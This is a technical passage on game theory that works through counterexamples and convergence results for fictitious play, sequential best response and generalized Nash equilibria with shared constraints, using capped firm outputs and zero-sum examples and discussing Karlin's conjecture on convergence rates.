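Distributional play gives a usable answer here. If the owner chooses either 0 or 100 when indifferent, the record converges to 100 units in 30 per cent of rounds and none in the rest. This mixed strategy is part of an equilibrium.

### Best responses that jump

In the three-firm game with a fixed cost of 1,000 for opening a plant, a firm's best response drops from about 31.6 to 0 once its rivals' total output passes about 56.8. The fixed cost makes profit non-concave, because a small output earns less than either no output or a large output.

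If all three firms start at zero and reply simultaneously to each other's average outputs, each firm's average goes 0, 30, 20, 25, 27, 28, 28.6, 25 and so on. The averages converge to about 28.4, because all three firms open their plants when the averages are below that level and shut them when the averages are above it. This is not an equilibrium, since each firm would lose about 10 if all three produced 28.4, and would do better to shut.

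If the firms in the same game take turns replying, they reach an equilibrium in one round. The first firm produces 60, and the others stay shut because they could earn at most 900, which is less than the fixed cost. The game has a potential, but the proof for averaged replies requires the potential to be concave in each firm's output, and this one is not.

The firms' records, treated as mixed strategies, approach an equilibrium in which each firm opens with a probability of about 0.9 and has expected earnings of zero. The firms' actual results are worse because they always open together. In the long run, each loses about 205 in every round in which they produce.

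### Payoffs with no best response

All the procedures fail if a player has no best response. Suppose two shops sell the same product at a cost of 10 per unit, and 100 customers each buy one unit from the cheaper shop, splitting equally if the prices are the same. Against a rival's price of 50, a price of 49 earns 3,900 and a price of 49.99 earns 3,999. Every price below 50 earns less than some slightly higher price below 50, so there is no best one. The game still has an equilibrium, with both prices at 10. Danskin's theorem does not apply, even if the feasible sets are closed and bounded, because the payoffs are not continuous.

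If prices must be in whole cents, a best response exists again, and sequential replies bring the price down from 50 to about 10, one cent at a time, in about 4,000 moves. Averaged replies get stuck almost at once at 49.99. If both shops start at 50, each replies with 49.99, and the mean becomes 49.995. The best whole-cent reply to 49.995 is again 49.99. The mean keeps falling towards 49.99 but stays above it, so neither shop tries 49.98, although either could nearly double its profit by undercutting its rival's actual price of 49.99. Distributional play does not get stuck there, because a shop whose rival has charged exactly 49.99 in many rounds prefers 49.98.

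### Ties

With continuous decisions, too, whether play converges can depend on the tie-breaking rule. Suppose player 1 picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives the same payoff whatever happens, while player 2 wants to match that number. Every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium. If player 1 always keeps the same number, sequential replies stop changing after player 2's first move, and averaged replies converge.

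But player 1 may also choose 0 once, then 1 twice, then 0 four times, and so on, doubling the run length each time, because every one of these choices is a best response. Sequential best response then never settles, because player 2 has to follow each jump. Player 1's average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Player 2's average lags behind, and the two averages are still about 0.15 apart each time player 1 switches, so exploitability does not tend to zero either. A penalty on moving away from the previous decision would prevent this failure by keeping player 1's decision fixed.

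### A solver that stops at a local optimum

Facchinei and colleagues modify Powell's game so that it traps a local solver. They keep the same cost but forbid the third player any decision strictly between −1 and 1, which leaves two separate feasible intervals. At $(1,1,-1)$, the other players' decisions sum to zero for each of the first two players, so neither has a reason to move. The third player is at the upper end of the lower interval, where every small feasible move raises the cost. A solver that searches only nearby therefore finds no move that benefits any player.

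Yet the third player could jump to 1 and cut the cost from 1 to −3, or to 2 and cut it to −4. Sequential best response with such a solver stops at this point and wrongly reports an equilibrium. Averaged-decision play and distributional play also stay at this point if they start there, because every reply repeats the current decisions. Facchinei and colleagues use the example to warn against a different shortcut, minimizing the common cost over all three decisions at once. Standard minimization methods look for points where the cost has no downhill direction, and $(1,1,-1)$ is such a point. Minimizing over one player's decision is easier, because the third player only has to solve one convex problem on each interval and compare the two results.

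## Counterexamples in which one player's limits depend on the others' decisions

In every game so far, each player's feasible set stayed the same whatever the others did. But when firms share a pipeline or an emissions quota, what one firm uses is unavailable to the rest. *Four Lectures on Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems in Finite Dimensions* (Pang, 2019) describes player $i$'s feasible set as a moving set, $X_i(x_{-i})$, which changes with the others' decisions. In a *generalized Nash equilibrium*, every player's decision lies in that player's moving set, and no player can gain by switching to another decision in it. Exploitability means the same as before, except that each player now looks for a better decision only within $X_i(x_{-i})$.

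A *shared constraint* is a single restriction on the players' joint decision that binds every player. If $C$ is the set of joint decisions that satisfy it, player $i$ may choose anything that keeps the joint decision in $C$. Players may also face different constraints, so that one player's decision can violate a constraint that binds only another player.

### A cap on total output

Two of the firms from the earlier game each have the best response $(120-q_j)/2$ to the other's output $q_j$, and without a cap each would produce 40. If a regulator limits their total output to 60, a firm whose rival produces $q_j$ can produce at most $60-q_j$. Its best response without the cap, $60-q_j/2$, is at least that large, so it always produces as much as the cap allows. The equilibria are therefore exactly the non-negative splits of 60. The price is 70 at each of them, so the firms' total profit is always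 3,600, and only its division between them depends on the split.

Suppose the firms start from zero output and take turns replying to each other's latest output. If firm 1 moves first, it produces 60 and leaves nothing for firm 2, so play stops at $(60,0)$, where exploitability is zero. If firm 2 moves first, play stops at $(0,60)$. Sequential best response therefore finds an equilibrium, but the order of moves alone decides which firm earns 3,600 and which earns nothing.

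The outcome is worse if both firms reply at the same time. Each produces 60, and together they exceed the cap. Each then produces nothing because its rival has used the whole cap, and the cycle repeats.

### One price for the cap

One way to choose among these equilibria is to compare what each firm would pay for a little more room under the cap. At a split $(q_1,q_2)$ of 60, firm 1's marginal profit is $120-2q_1-q_2=q_2$, and firm 2's is $q_1$. These are the firms' multipliers, or marginal prices, on the cap. At $(60,0)$, firm 1 would pay nothing for more room and firm 2 would pay 60 per unit. A *variational equilibrium* is a generalized Nash equilibrium in which every player has the same multiplier on the shared constraint. Here it is $(30,30)$, where both multipliers are 30.

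Pang describes the common price as the decision of an additional "market player". If a regulator dropped the cap and charged both firms 30 per unit, each firm's best response would be $(90-q_j)/2$. The only equilibrium would then be 30 units each, which exactly meets the cap.

The name comes from a *variational inequality*. Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad (2026), in *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, define a variational equilibrium as a point $x^*$ in $C$ that satisfies such an inequality. In terms of payoffs it reads

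$$\sum_i\nabla_iu_i(x^*)\cdot(x_i-x_i^*)\le 0\quad\text{for every }x\text{ in }C .$$

When $C$ is convex and each payoff is concave in the player's own decision, every solution of the variational inequality is a generalized Nash equilibrium. The converse fails because the inequality must also hold for moves in which several players change their decisions at once. At the generalized Nash equilibrium $(60,0)$, the marginal profits are 0 and 60, so a joint move to $(30,30)$ gives the sum $0\cdot(-30)+60\cdot30=1{,}800$. Since this is positive, $(60,0)$ is not a solution.

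Sun, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *A Symmetric Gauss-Seidel Based Alternating Proximal ALM for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, use an equivalent test based on total gains. All players propose new decisions that together satisfy the shared constraint, and each player's gain is calculated as if the others kept their current decisions. A point is a variational equilibrium exactly when no joint proposal has a positive total gain. At $(60,0)$, the proposal with the largest total gain is $(45,15)$, where firm 1 would lose 225 and firm 2 would gain 675. Because the total gain is 450, $(60,0)$ is not a variational equilibrium, although its exploitability is zero.

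Using the same multiplier for every player on a shared constraint is only a convention. Pustilnik and Borrelli (2025) note in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* that it has become so standard that many papers adopt it without saying so. In one of their examples, player 1 minimizes $(x-1)^2$ and player 2 minimizes $(y-\tfrac12)^2$, subject to the shared constraint $x+y\le1$. Every point on the line segment from $(1,0)$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ is an equilibrium, and the variational one is $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$. Sequential best response from $(0,0)$ stops at $(1,0)$ if player 1 starts and at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ if player 2 starts. These are also the points each player would choose if allowed to decide first.

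The second example is a race in which requiring equal Lagrange multipliers gives an odd result. Car 3 is ahead of car 2 in the same lane, and car 2 cannot pass it. The driver of car 3 wants to hold car 2 back and to spend as little effort as possible, and standing still at position 0.75 does both. In the variational equilibrium, however, both cars finish at 1.125, because the two drivers must have the same multiplier on the constraint that separates them. Any shared finishing position from 0.75 to 1.125 is an equilibrium.

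Pustilnik and Borrelli reach such alternatives by fixing the ratio between the players' prices in advance. In the capped firms' game, if firm 2's price is twice firm 1's, the split is $(40,20)$. Any positive ratio gives a split in which both firms produce. The method cannot reach the ends $(60,0)$ and $(0,60)$, where plain turn-taking stops, because one firm's price is zero there.

### Averages that break the cap

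When players share a constraint, their simultaneous replies can violate it together even if each reply is feasible against the others' averages. Suppose three firms face the cap of 60 on total output and reply simultaneously to each other's average outputs, starting from zero. Each firm sees room for 60 and makes 60. Each firm's average of 0 and 60 is then 30, so the averages total 90 and exceed the cap.

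In the next round, the average outputs of each firm's rivals total 60, so each firm produces nothing and the averages fall to 20. They stay there, at the variational equilibrium, but only because the firms start with equal outputs and there are three of them. With four firms, the first averages are again 30, but each firm's rivals account for 90, so no output satisfies the cap and the procedure cannot continue.

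If the players instead take turns, the averages stay in $C$, provided that $C$ contains the straight line between any two of its points that differ in only one player's decision. This is because each update moves one player's average part of the way toward a feasible reply. With two firms starting from zero, the averages leave $60/(t+1)^2$ of the cap unused after $t$ rounds, so they approach an equilibrium, about $(38.7,21.3)$, that still favours the firm that moves first.

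A coordinator could instead choose all the replies together, picking the joint proposal in $C$ with the highest total gain. If $C$ is convex, the averages then always satisfy the constraint. Three firms starting from zero would each reply with 20 in every round, and their averages would rise toward 20, starting with 10, 13.3, 15 and 16. But this gives up the main attraction of fictitious play, that each player solves only their own problem.

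The definition of distributional play must specify whether a constraint has to hold against every recorded decision or only on average. Suppose a firm's rival has made 0 once and 60 once. If the firm's cap must hold against both decisions, the firm can never produce again, but if it must hold only on average, the firm may make up to 30. In *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) use averages when they extend finite games with constraints to mixed strategies.

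### Constraints that players do not share

When players have different constraints, even taking turns can fail. *The Gauss-Seidel Method for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems of Polynomials* (Nie, Tang and Xu, 2020) gives three small two-player examples. The paper adds a small penalty on the distance a player moves, discussed below, but the penalty does not cause the failures.

In one game, player 2 must keep $x_1+x_2^2\le1$, but this constraint does not apply to player 1, who wants $x_1$ to be large. Play starts at the feasible point $(0,1)$. Player 1 moves to $x_1=2$, and player 2 then has no feasible decision, because the constraint would require $x_2^2\le-1$. This cannot happen with a shared constraint when players take turns from a feasible start, because each move leaves the joint decision in the shared feasible set $C$, so the next player can always keep their current decision.

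In another game, player 1 minimizes $x_1$ subject to $x_1 \ge x_2$, and player 2 minimizes $x_1x_2$ subject to $x_1^2+x_2^2=2$. From $(1,1)$, player 2 switches to −1, player 1 follows, player 2 switches back to 1, and player 1 follows again. At the end of each full round, play is at $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, alternating forever. No method could find an equilibrium here, because none exists. Player 1's best choice is always to match player 2, which on the circle is possible only at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and at both points player 2 gains by changing sign. Nie and colleagues put a weight of 0.001 on the penalty for changing a decision. With a weight above ½, the penalty on player 2's jump would exceed the gain of 2, so play would stop at $(1,1)$ and appear to have converged even though that point is not an equilibrium.

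In one game, alternating best responses converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. Player 1 wants $x_1$ to be as small as possible, subject to $x_1\ge0$ and $x_2(x_1-x_2-1)\ge0$. If $x_2$ is positive, this means $x_1\ge1+x_2$. If $x_2$ is zero, player 1 can go down to 0. Player 2's best response is $(x_1-1)/2$ when that is positive, and 0 otherwise. Starting from $x_2=0.5$, alternating best responses without averaging give $(1.5,0.25)$, $(1.25,0.125)$, $(1.125,0.0625)$ and so on, which converge to $(1,0)$. This is not an equilibrium because player 1 can move to 0 when $x_2=0$. The equilibrium is $(0,0)$.

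Exploitability tends to zero along this run, although the limit is not an equilibrium. At $(1.125,0.0625)$ player 1 could gain only 0.0625 and player 2 nothing. Player 1's possible gain halves in every round, but at the limit it is 1. In games with fixed feasible sets and continuous payoffs, exploitability is continuous, so a run whose exploitability tends to zero can approach only equilibria. That guarantee does not hold when a feasible set jumps as the other player's decision changes.

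The missing property is *inner semicontinuity*, which means that whenever the others' decisions converge, every decision feasible at the limit is the limit of decisions that were feasible along the way. In the last game, 0 is feasible for player 1 at the limit, but every feasible decision before it was above 1. Nie and colleagues prove that if play converges, the penalty weight tends to zero, and every player's feasible set has this property, then the limit is an equilibrium. Feasible sets defined by linear constraints, such as a cap on total output, always have it.

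### When an equilibrium exists

The alternating game shows that a generalized Nash equilibrium need not exist. Gerard Debreu proved in 1952 that one does exist, even if players have different constraints, when payoffs are suitably concave and every player has a feasible decision whatever the others do. In 1965, J. Ben Rosen replaced the feasibility condition with a shared constraint whose set $C$ is convex.

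Both conditions rule out simple cases. Jordan and Kamgarpour consider two players who choose numbers from 0 to 1, with the product $(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12)$ kept between 1/111 and 1/11. The numbers must both be above ½ or both below it, so $C$ consists of two separate curved strips and is not convex. If one player chooses ½, the other has no feasible decision.

Their theorem covers this game. It requires that the players share the constraints, that at least one joint decision is feasible, and that each payoff and constraint function is concave in each player's own decision. It also requires that at every point of $C$, each player can move in some direction that loosens all the binding constraints at once. This last condition excludes sudden jumps in the feasible sets. If the lower limit on the product were 0 instead of 1/111, the condition would fail at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, where a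 player's feasible set jumps from half the interval to all of it.

In the proof, the players reply one after another, because their joint decision might leave $C$ if they all replied at once. Jordan and Kamgarpour treat a full round of replies as a single map from $C$ to itself. They show that each connected piece of $C$ can be shrunk continuously to a point within itself, by contracting it along one player's decisions at a time. A continuous map from such a piece to itself has a fixed point, and a fixed point of a full round of replies is an equilibrium. To make each reply unique, they subtract a small quadratic term from the payoffs, then let that term go to zero.

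So each piece of $C$ contains an equilibrium. Players who take turns never leave the piece they start in, because a player's feasible decisions, given the others', form a convex set. In the example with two strips, the starting point determines whether both players end above ½ or below it. The theorem does not imply that sequential replies converge.

If the players don't share the same constraints, an equilibrium may not exist, even when every function is linear. Suppose two players choose numbers from 0 to 1 and both want theirs to be small. Player 1's only constraint is $x_2\ge0.5$, and player 2's is $x_1\ge0.5$, so each depends on the other to satisfy it. At any feasible point both numbers are at least 0.5, but either player could do better by dropping to 0 without breaking their own constraint, so there is no equilibrium. Jordan and Kamgarpour cite proofs that two-player zero-sum games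 with concave-convex payoffs become computationally intractable if the players face different coupled constraints.

### Regularized best response

Facchinei and colleagues combine a shared constraint with a potential. In a *generalized potential game*, each player's feasible set depends only on a shared closed set $C$, the others' decisions, and that player's own fixed limits. A continuous function $P$ rises whenever a player makes a feasible move that raises their own payoff, and if the player's gain is large, the rise in $P$ must not be close to zero. The firms with the cap play such a game, with the same potential as before.

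Their method is sequential best response with a penalty on moving far. In round $k$, player $i$ chooses

$$x_i^{k+1}\in\arg\max_{z\in X_i}\;u_i(z,x_{-i})-\tau_k\,\|z-x_i^k\|^2 ,$$

where $x_{-i}$ contains the others' latest decisions, $X_i$ is the set those decisions allow, and $\tau_k$ is the weight on the penalty. Facchinei and colleagues prove convergence results in three settings, always assuming that payoffs are continuous and feasible sets inner semicontinuous.

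When each payoff is concave in the player's own decision and each player's feasible set is convex, a fixed positive penalty weight $\tau$ guarantees that every limit point is an equilibrium, but not that the whole run converges to one. A player can stay put at no penalty, so a move of length $d$ must raise that player's payoff by at least $\tau d^2$. The potential therefore never falls, and it converges if the run keeps returning near some point. The gains and the lengths of the moves then tend to zero, which rules out endless long moves like those in Powell's game. The method solved that game in eight rounds with a weight of 0.5. Near a limit point the penalty's slope, $2\tau$ times the length of the move, also tends to zero, so the limit satisfies the same first-order condition as a best response without a penalty. Because the payoffs are concave, each player's decision there is a global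 optimum given the others' decisions.

If payoffs aren't concave, a fixed weight on the penalty for moving can keep a player at a point that isn't an equilibrium. Facchinei and colleagues construct such a game for any weight $\tau$. Player 1 chooses $x$ from 0 to 1 to minimize $-\tfrac{\tau}{2}x^2+xy$, and player 2 chooses $y\ge0$ to minimize $y^2+xy$, with the shared constraint $y\le x+1$. The only equilibrium is $(1,0)$. At $(0,0)$, player 1 could lower its objective by $\tau/2$ by moving to 1, but the penalty for that move is $\tau$, so play stays at $(0,0)$.

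The weight therefore has to shrink, and the rule for this is

$$\tau_{k+1}=\max\big\{\min[\tau_k,\ \text{the longest move in round }k],\ 0.1\,\tau_k\big\}.$$

The weight stays the same while some player's moves are longer than the weight, and it falls by at most a factor of ten per round. In the game just described, nobody moves in the first round, so the weight drops to $0.1\tau$. Player 1 then gains by jumping to 1, and play reaches the equilibrium. The guarantee is weaker for non-concave games than for concave games. It applies only to limit points of the rounds in which the weight falls, although Nie and colleagues restate it for every limit point. Each player must also solve a non-concave problem to its global optimum in every round.

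With two players, every limit point of plain sequential best response is an equilibrium, as in the earlier argument for fixed feasible sets. It is enough that $P$ rises whenever the moving player's payoff does, without concavity or a penalty.

Sagratella, in *Algorithms for generalized potential games with mixed-integer variables*, avoids the penalty for any number of players by seeking an approximate equilibrium. A player moves only if the gain exceeds a chosen tolerance. If the potential changes by exactly the player's gain, each move raises the potential by more than the tolerance, so play stops after finitely many moves.

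### Why the first mover still matters

With regularization, the outcome still depends on who moves first. At an equilibrium, every player's current decision is a best response and keeping it incurs no penalty, so no player has a reason to change. Every split of 60 is therefore a resting point of the regularized method, including $(60,0)$. The penalty changes only the path play takes to one of them. The table shows two firms starting from zero, with firm 1 moving first.

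| Penalty weight | Firm 1's final output | Firm 2's final output | Rounds until play stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 30.97 | 29.03 | 9 |

With a weight of 1, firm 1 produces 30 in the first round and firm 2 produces 22.5. In the second round firm 1 would like to produce 39.4 but has room for only 37.5, which fills the cap. If firm 2 moves first, the outputs swap. A heavier weight shortens the steps and so reduces the advantage of going first, but the outcome still depends on the starting point. Starting from $(30,0)$, play leads to about $(41.1,18.9)$ even with a very heavy weight.

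The equilibrium that the regularized method reaches also depends on the units in which players measure their payoffs. Nie and colleagues give a generalized potential game in which two players choose numbers from 1 to 10 with $x_1\ge x_2$. Player 1 minimizes $x_1+x_2$, and player 2 maximizes $x_1x_2$. Every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium. Plain turn-taking from $(10,1)$ ends at $(1,1)$ if player 1 starts and at $(10,10)$ if player 2 starts. The regularized method with a penalty weight of 1 ends at $(9,9)$ and $(9.5,9.5)$ respectively, because player 2's payoff is much steeper and so player 2 takes longer steps. Dividing player 2's payoff by 100 doesn't change either player's best responses, but the regularized method then stops at about $(1.47,1.47)$ when player 1 starts.

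Someone who can see all the payoffs can avoid the dependence on order by maximizing the potential $P$ over $C$. In the capped game, $P=3{,}600+q_1q_2$ wherever the total is 60, so the maximum is at $(30,30)$. But standard methods can fail to reach the maximum when $P$ is not concave, as in the modified version of Powell's game. Facchinei and colleagues add that players in a large network may be unable to share the information this approach requires.

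Different potentials can select different equilibria. Sagratella observes that if each payoff depends only on the player's own decision, any sum of the payoffs with positive weights is a potential. In Pustilnik and Borrelli's game with $x+y\le1$, equal weights give $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$. Giving player 1's payoff three times the weight of player 2's gives $(\tfrac78,\tfrac18)$, where player 1's multiplier for the shared constraint is a third of player 2's.

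Some equilibria do not maximize any potential. In Sagratella's example, player 1 chooses a number from 0 to 4 and player 2 chooses a whole number. Each wants their own number to be large, and the shared constraint is $x_1\le x_2\le x_1+\tfrac12$. The equilibria are $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(4,4)$. Both players prefer $(4,4)$, but if they start at $(0,0)$ and take turns, they never move, because neither can increase their number alone.

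### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Another approach is to replace the shared constraint with a penalty for violating it. Each player's feasible set is then fixed, so the procedures from earlier sections apply again. Suppose each firm pays $\rho$ for every unit by which total output exceeds 60. A split of 60 remains an equilibrium if neither firm's marginal price on the cap is above $\rho$. Every split is therefore an equilibrium when $\rho$ is at least 60. At $\rho=40$, only the splits from $(20,40)$ to $(40,20)$ are equilibria, and at $\rho=30$, only $(30,30)$ is. When $\rho$ is below 30, the firms exceed the cap. At $\rho=15$, for example, each produces 35.

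The first mover still has an advantage when the firms take turns. With $\rho=40$ and firm 1 moving first, outputs starting from zero go $(60,10)$, $(50,15)$, $(45,17.5)$ and so on toward $(40,20)$, which is the best for firm 1 of the remaining equilibria. A penalty of exactly 30 would lead to the variational equilibrium, but 30 is the multiplier on the shared constraint at that equilibrium, and nobody knows it before solving the game.

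Sun and colleagues identify this as the main practical obstacle. The required size of the penalty isn't known in advance, so an outer loop has to raise it while an inner loop solves a game for each value. The penalty also has a kink where the constraint begins to bind, which complicates the players' problems. In potential games, the method of Facchinei and colleagues handles joint constraints directly by having players take turns from a feasible start, so Sun and colleagues go too far when they write that best-response methods cannot do this.

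A smooth penalty removes the kink. If each firm pays $\tfrac{\rho}{2}$ times the square of the excess over 60, the game has a smooth, strictly concave potential, so turn-taking converges to the single equilibrium whichever firm starts. Both firms face the same marginal charge, so this equilibrium approaches the variational one as $\rho$ grows. But the firms always exceed the cap a little, and turn-taking converges more slowly when $\rho$ is larger.

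| Penalty $\rho$ | Output of each firm | Excess over the cap | Rounds of turn-taking to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 12 | about 1 |
| 10 | 31.3 | 2.6 | about 4 |
| 100 | 30.15 | 0.3 | about 35 |

With a large $\rho$, each firm mainly fills whatever room its rival leaves, as it does under the cap itself, and the firms move toward an equal split very slowly. Sun and colleagues describe the same difficulty in larger problems, where heavy penalties make the games *ill-conditioned*, meaning that small errors in some directions are very hard to correct.

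Their own method is an *augmented Lagrangian* method. It combines a moderate penalty with a repeatedly updated estimate of the common price, so the penalty does not have to grow without limit. It replaces the payoffs with quadratic approximations and updates the players in turn, so each update is a quadratic problem without constraints and no step solves a whole game. The method converges to a variational equilibrium if the shared constraints are linear and the marginal payoffs are *monotone* and Lipschitz continuous. Monotone means that along any move from one joint decision to another, the sum of the players' marginal payoffs, each multiplied by that player's change in decision, does not rise. The zero-sum game $U=xy$ just meets this condition. Many earlier methods that split the problem among the players need *strong* monotonicity, in which the marginal payoffs must fall at no less than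 some fixed positive rate, or a similar condition, and $xy$ is not strongly monotone.

Jordan and Kamgarpour add the same term to each player's payoff, $\eta$ times the logarithm of the unused room, which falls without limit as the room runs out. The method assumes a starting point strictly inside the constraints, because finding a feasible point can be computationally intractable when $C$ is not convex. All players then move simultaneously up the slope of their new payoffs, with steps that shrink near the boundary so that the joint decision never leaves $C$. In potential games the method finds an approximate equilibrium, under smoothness conditions and a stronger version of the requirement that players can move away from the boundary.

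In the capped game, the logarithm gives both firms the same marginal penalty for approaching the cap. With $\eta=30$ the only equilibrium is about 29.5 each, and it approaches 30 each as $\eta$ shrinks. The order of moves no longer affects the final outcome, but it affects the path for a long time. If the firms take turns making full best responses to the new payoffs, starting from zero, they produce $(56.1,3.3)$ after one round and are still at $(48.1,11.3)$ after five.

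### Solving the variational inequality directly

The simplest direct method has every player take a small step in the direction of their own marginal payoff, then moves the joint decision to the nearest point of $C$. With a step of 0.1 from $(60,0)$, firm 2 moves to 6 and firm 1 stays at 60. The nearest split that respects the cap is $(57,3)$, and further steps lead to $(30,30)$. Tatarenko and colleagues point out that, with nonlinear constraints, finding the nearest point is an optimization problem in every round, and that players cannot solve it separately because it requires everybody's decisions. The usual alternative gives each player a copy of the common price, but the players must then exchange their copies until they agree. Nonlinear constraints also invalidate the convergence proofs for fixed step sizes.

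Their own method uses no prices. It starts from a smooth convex penalty $\Psi$ that is zero exactly when the shared constraints hold, and each player updates

$$x_i^{t+1}=\Pi_i\big[x_i^t-\gamma\,\nabla_i\Psi(x^t)+\eta\,\varepsilon_t\,\nabla_iu_i(x^t)\big],$$

where $\Pi_i$ moves a point to the nearest one in player $i$'s own fixed set. The factor $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks toward zero slowly, for example as $1/(t+1)^{2/3}$. The payoffs therefore count for less and less beside the penalty, which has the effect of a penalty that grows during the run. Nobody has to guess its final size, and there is no inner loop.

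Tatarenko and colleagues prove that the decisions, not only their averages, converge to the variational equilibrium. The constraints must be convex, and the marginal payoffs must be Lipschitz continuous and strongly monotone, which also makes this equilibrium unique. The step $\gamma$ must be small enough given the penalty's slope. Decisions that violate the constraints only slightly must also be close to a feasible point. The constraint $a^2\le0$ does not meet this condition, because $a=0.1$ violates it by only 0.01 but lies 0.1 away from the only feasible point. The condition holds if some joint decision satisfies every shared constraint strictly. In a second version, players communicate only with their neighbours in a network and keep estimates of everyone else's decisions.

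Neither of these methods uses best responses. In the step from $(60,0)$ to $(57,3)$, firm 1 cuts its profit from 3,600 to 3,420, which a firm acting in its own interest would never do. Facchinei and colleagues find taking turns appealing because in many applications it describes how the players actually behave. A calculation that ends at $(30,30)$ therefore does not predict what two firms would do if one could fill the cap first.

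## Proved bounds on the speed of convergence

Most convergence proofs for averaged replies do not bound the number of rounds. In the three-firm game, however, we can calculate the speed exactly.

### Averages and turns with linear demand

Suppose all firms reply at once to each other's average outputs, and let $d_t$ be the difference between two firms' averages after $t$ decisions. The firm with the larger average faces rivals whose total is smaller by $d_t$, so its reply is larger by $d_t/2$. The next difference is

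$$d_{t+1}=d_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\Big(\frac{d_t}{2}-d_t\Big)=\Big(1-\frac{1}{2(t+1)}\Big)d_t .$$

The product of these factors is close to $2/\sqrt{\pi t}$, so differences between firms shrink as $t^{-1/2}$. If the firms start at 60, 0 and 0, the difference between the first firm and the others is 60 at the start and still 6.8 after a hundred decisions.

When the firms take turns, each round multiplies their errors by the same matrix, whose largest eigenvalues have absolute value $1/\sqrt8$, about 0.35. The errors therefore shrink geometrically, and each extra digit of accuracy takes about 2.2 more rounds. When the firms respond to averages of past decisions, each extra digit multiplies the total number of rounds by 100.

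| All outputs within | Rounds of turn-taking from zero | Decisions with averages, starting at 60, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 4 | about 2,000 |
| 0.1 units | 7 | about 204,000 |
| 0.01 units | 9 | about 20 million |

Exploitability falls faster than the distance from equilibrium because each firm's possible gain is the square of its distance from its best response. Under averaging, exploitability shrinks as $1/t$, so each extra digit of accuracy takes ten times as many rounds. Adding firms slows turn-taking, which needs about 9.5 rounds per digit with ten firms. Under averaging, differences between firms' decisions shrink as $t^{-1/2}$ however many firms there are.

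The exponent depends on how strongly players react to each other. If the best-response map multiplies a small error by $\lambda$, averaging multiplies it by $1-(1-\lambda)/(t+1)$ in each round, so the error shrinks as $t^{-(1-\lambda)}$. In the firms' game, $\lambda$ is ½ for differences between firms. If $\lambda$ is a complex eigenvalue, its real part replaces it in the exponent.

The exponent in the convergence rate can be very small even when convergence is guaranteed. Suppose two players' best responses are each 0.9 times the other's decision, and both players start at 1. If they respond simultaneously to each other's latest decisions, the error halves about every seven rounds. If they respond to the averages of past decisions, the error shrinks as $t^{-0.1}$, so each halving requires the total number of rounds to grow by a factor of 1,024. More generally, if the best-response map is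 a contraction with constant $L$, the distance from the averages to the equilibrium is at most a constant multiple of $t^{-(1-L)}$.

### Karlin's conjecture

For finite zero-sum games, researchers usually measure the speed of convergence by exploitability, or duality gap. Robinson's induction implies that in a game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the gap is at most of order $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$, a rate that Harold Shapiro derived in 1958. In a ten-by-ten game this is $t^{-1/18}$, so halving the bound takes $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, times as many rounds.

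Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/2}$ in every finite zero-sum game, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Later research on online learning made this plausible. A player's *regret* is how much better the player would have done by using the best single option in every round. The gap between the two players' averages and equilibrium is the sum of their regrets divided by $t$. Several relatives of fictitious play keep regret of order $\sqrt t$ against any opponent. Fictitious play has no such guarantee, because an opponent who anticipates its replies can make regret grow in proportion to $t$.

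Rock-paper-scissors shows how the $1/\sqrt t$ rate arises. If both players start with the same option and break ties the same way, they always choose the same option. An option's score is the total it would have earned against the opponent's past choices, and the gap is twice the top score divided by $t$. An option earns nothing against itself, so the top score can rise only when the players switch. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) derives the sequence of choices when a fixed order settles ties. In cycle $k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, the players choose rock $6k+1$ times, then paper $6k+3$ times, then scissors $6k+5$ times. Each cycle raises the top score by 2. After $k$ cycles, $9k^2$ rounds have passed and the top score is $2k$, so the gap is $4/(9k) = 4/(3\sqrt t)$.

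The gap therefore falls to 0.1 after about 180 rounds. *On Randomized Fictitious Play for Approximating Saddle Points Over Convex Sets* (Elbassioni, Makino and colleagues, 2013) quotes Shapiro's explicit bound, which guarantees a gap of $\varepsilon$ within $(2^{m+n}/\varepsilon)^{m+n-2}$ rounds. For a three-by-three game and a gap of 0.1, that is about 170 billion rounds.

Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted Karlin's strong conjecture in 2014 for the case in which ties may be broken arbitrarily. In their game, each player picks one of $n$ options, and player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the choices match. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* describes a run whose gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/n}$. The construction starts with two options, where a suitable choice among ties gives $t^{-1/2}$, and embeds that run in a game with three.

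Suppose player 1 has chosen all three options equally often, while player 2 has chosen option 3 most. Player 1 then repeats option 3, and player 2 chooses options 1 and 2 until player 2's three counts are equal. Options 1 and 2 are now tied for both players, so they can play the slow two-option run on them until player 1's counts are equal again. This adds as much to the unscaled gap (the gap times $t$) as a new two-option run would. Repeating this gives a rate of $t^{-1/3}$, and further nesting gives $t^{-1/n}$. The result also holds when players alternate.

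The run depends on a tie-breaking rule that changes over time to keep convergence slow. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) shows that a fixed order of preference among tied options restores the $t^{-1/2}$ rate in the same game. The theorem covers every payoff table with positive entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Play alternates between two kinds of phase, and the unscaled gap rises by at most a constant over each pair of phases. Each pair lasts at least as many rounds as the unscaled gap at its start. After $s$ pairs, the unscaled gap is therefore at most of order $s$. If it grows in proportion to $s$, the pairs take about $s^2$ rounds, so the unscaled gap is of order $\sqrt t$. For the matching game, the paper also proves that the gap is at least of order $1/(n\sqrt t)$.

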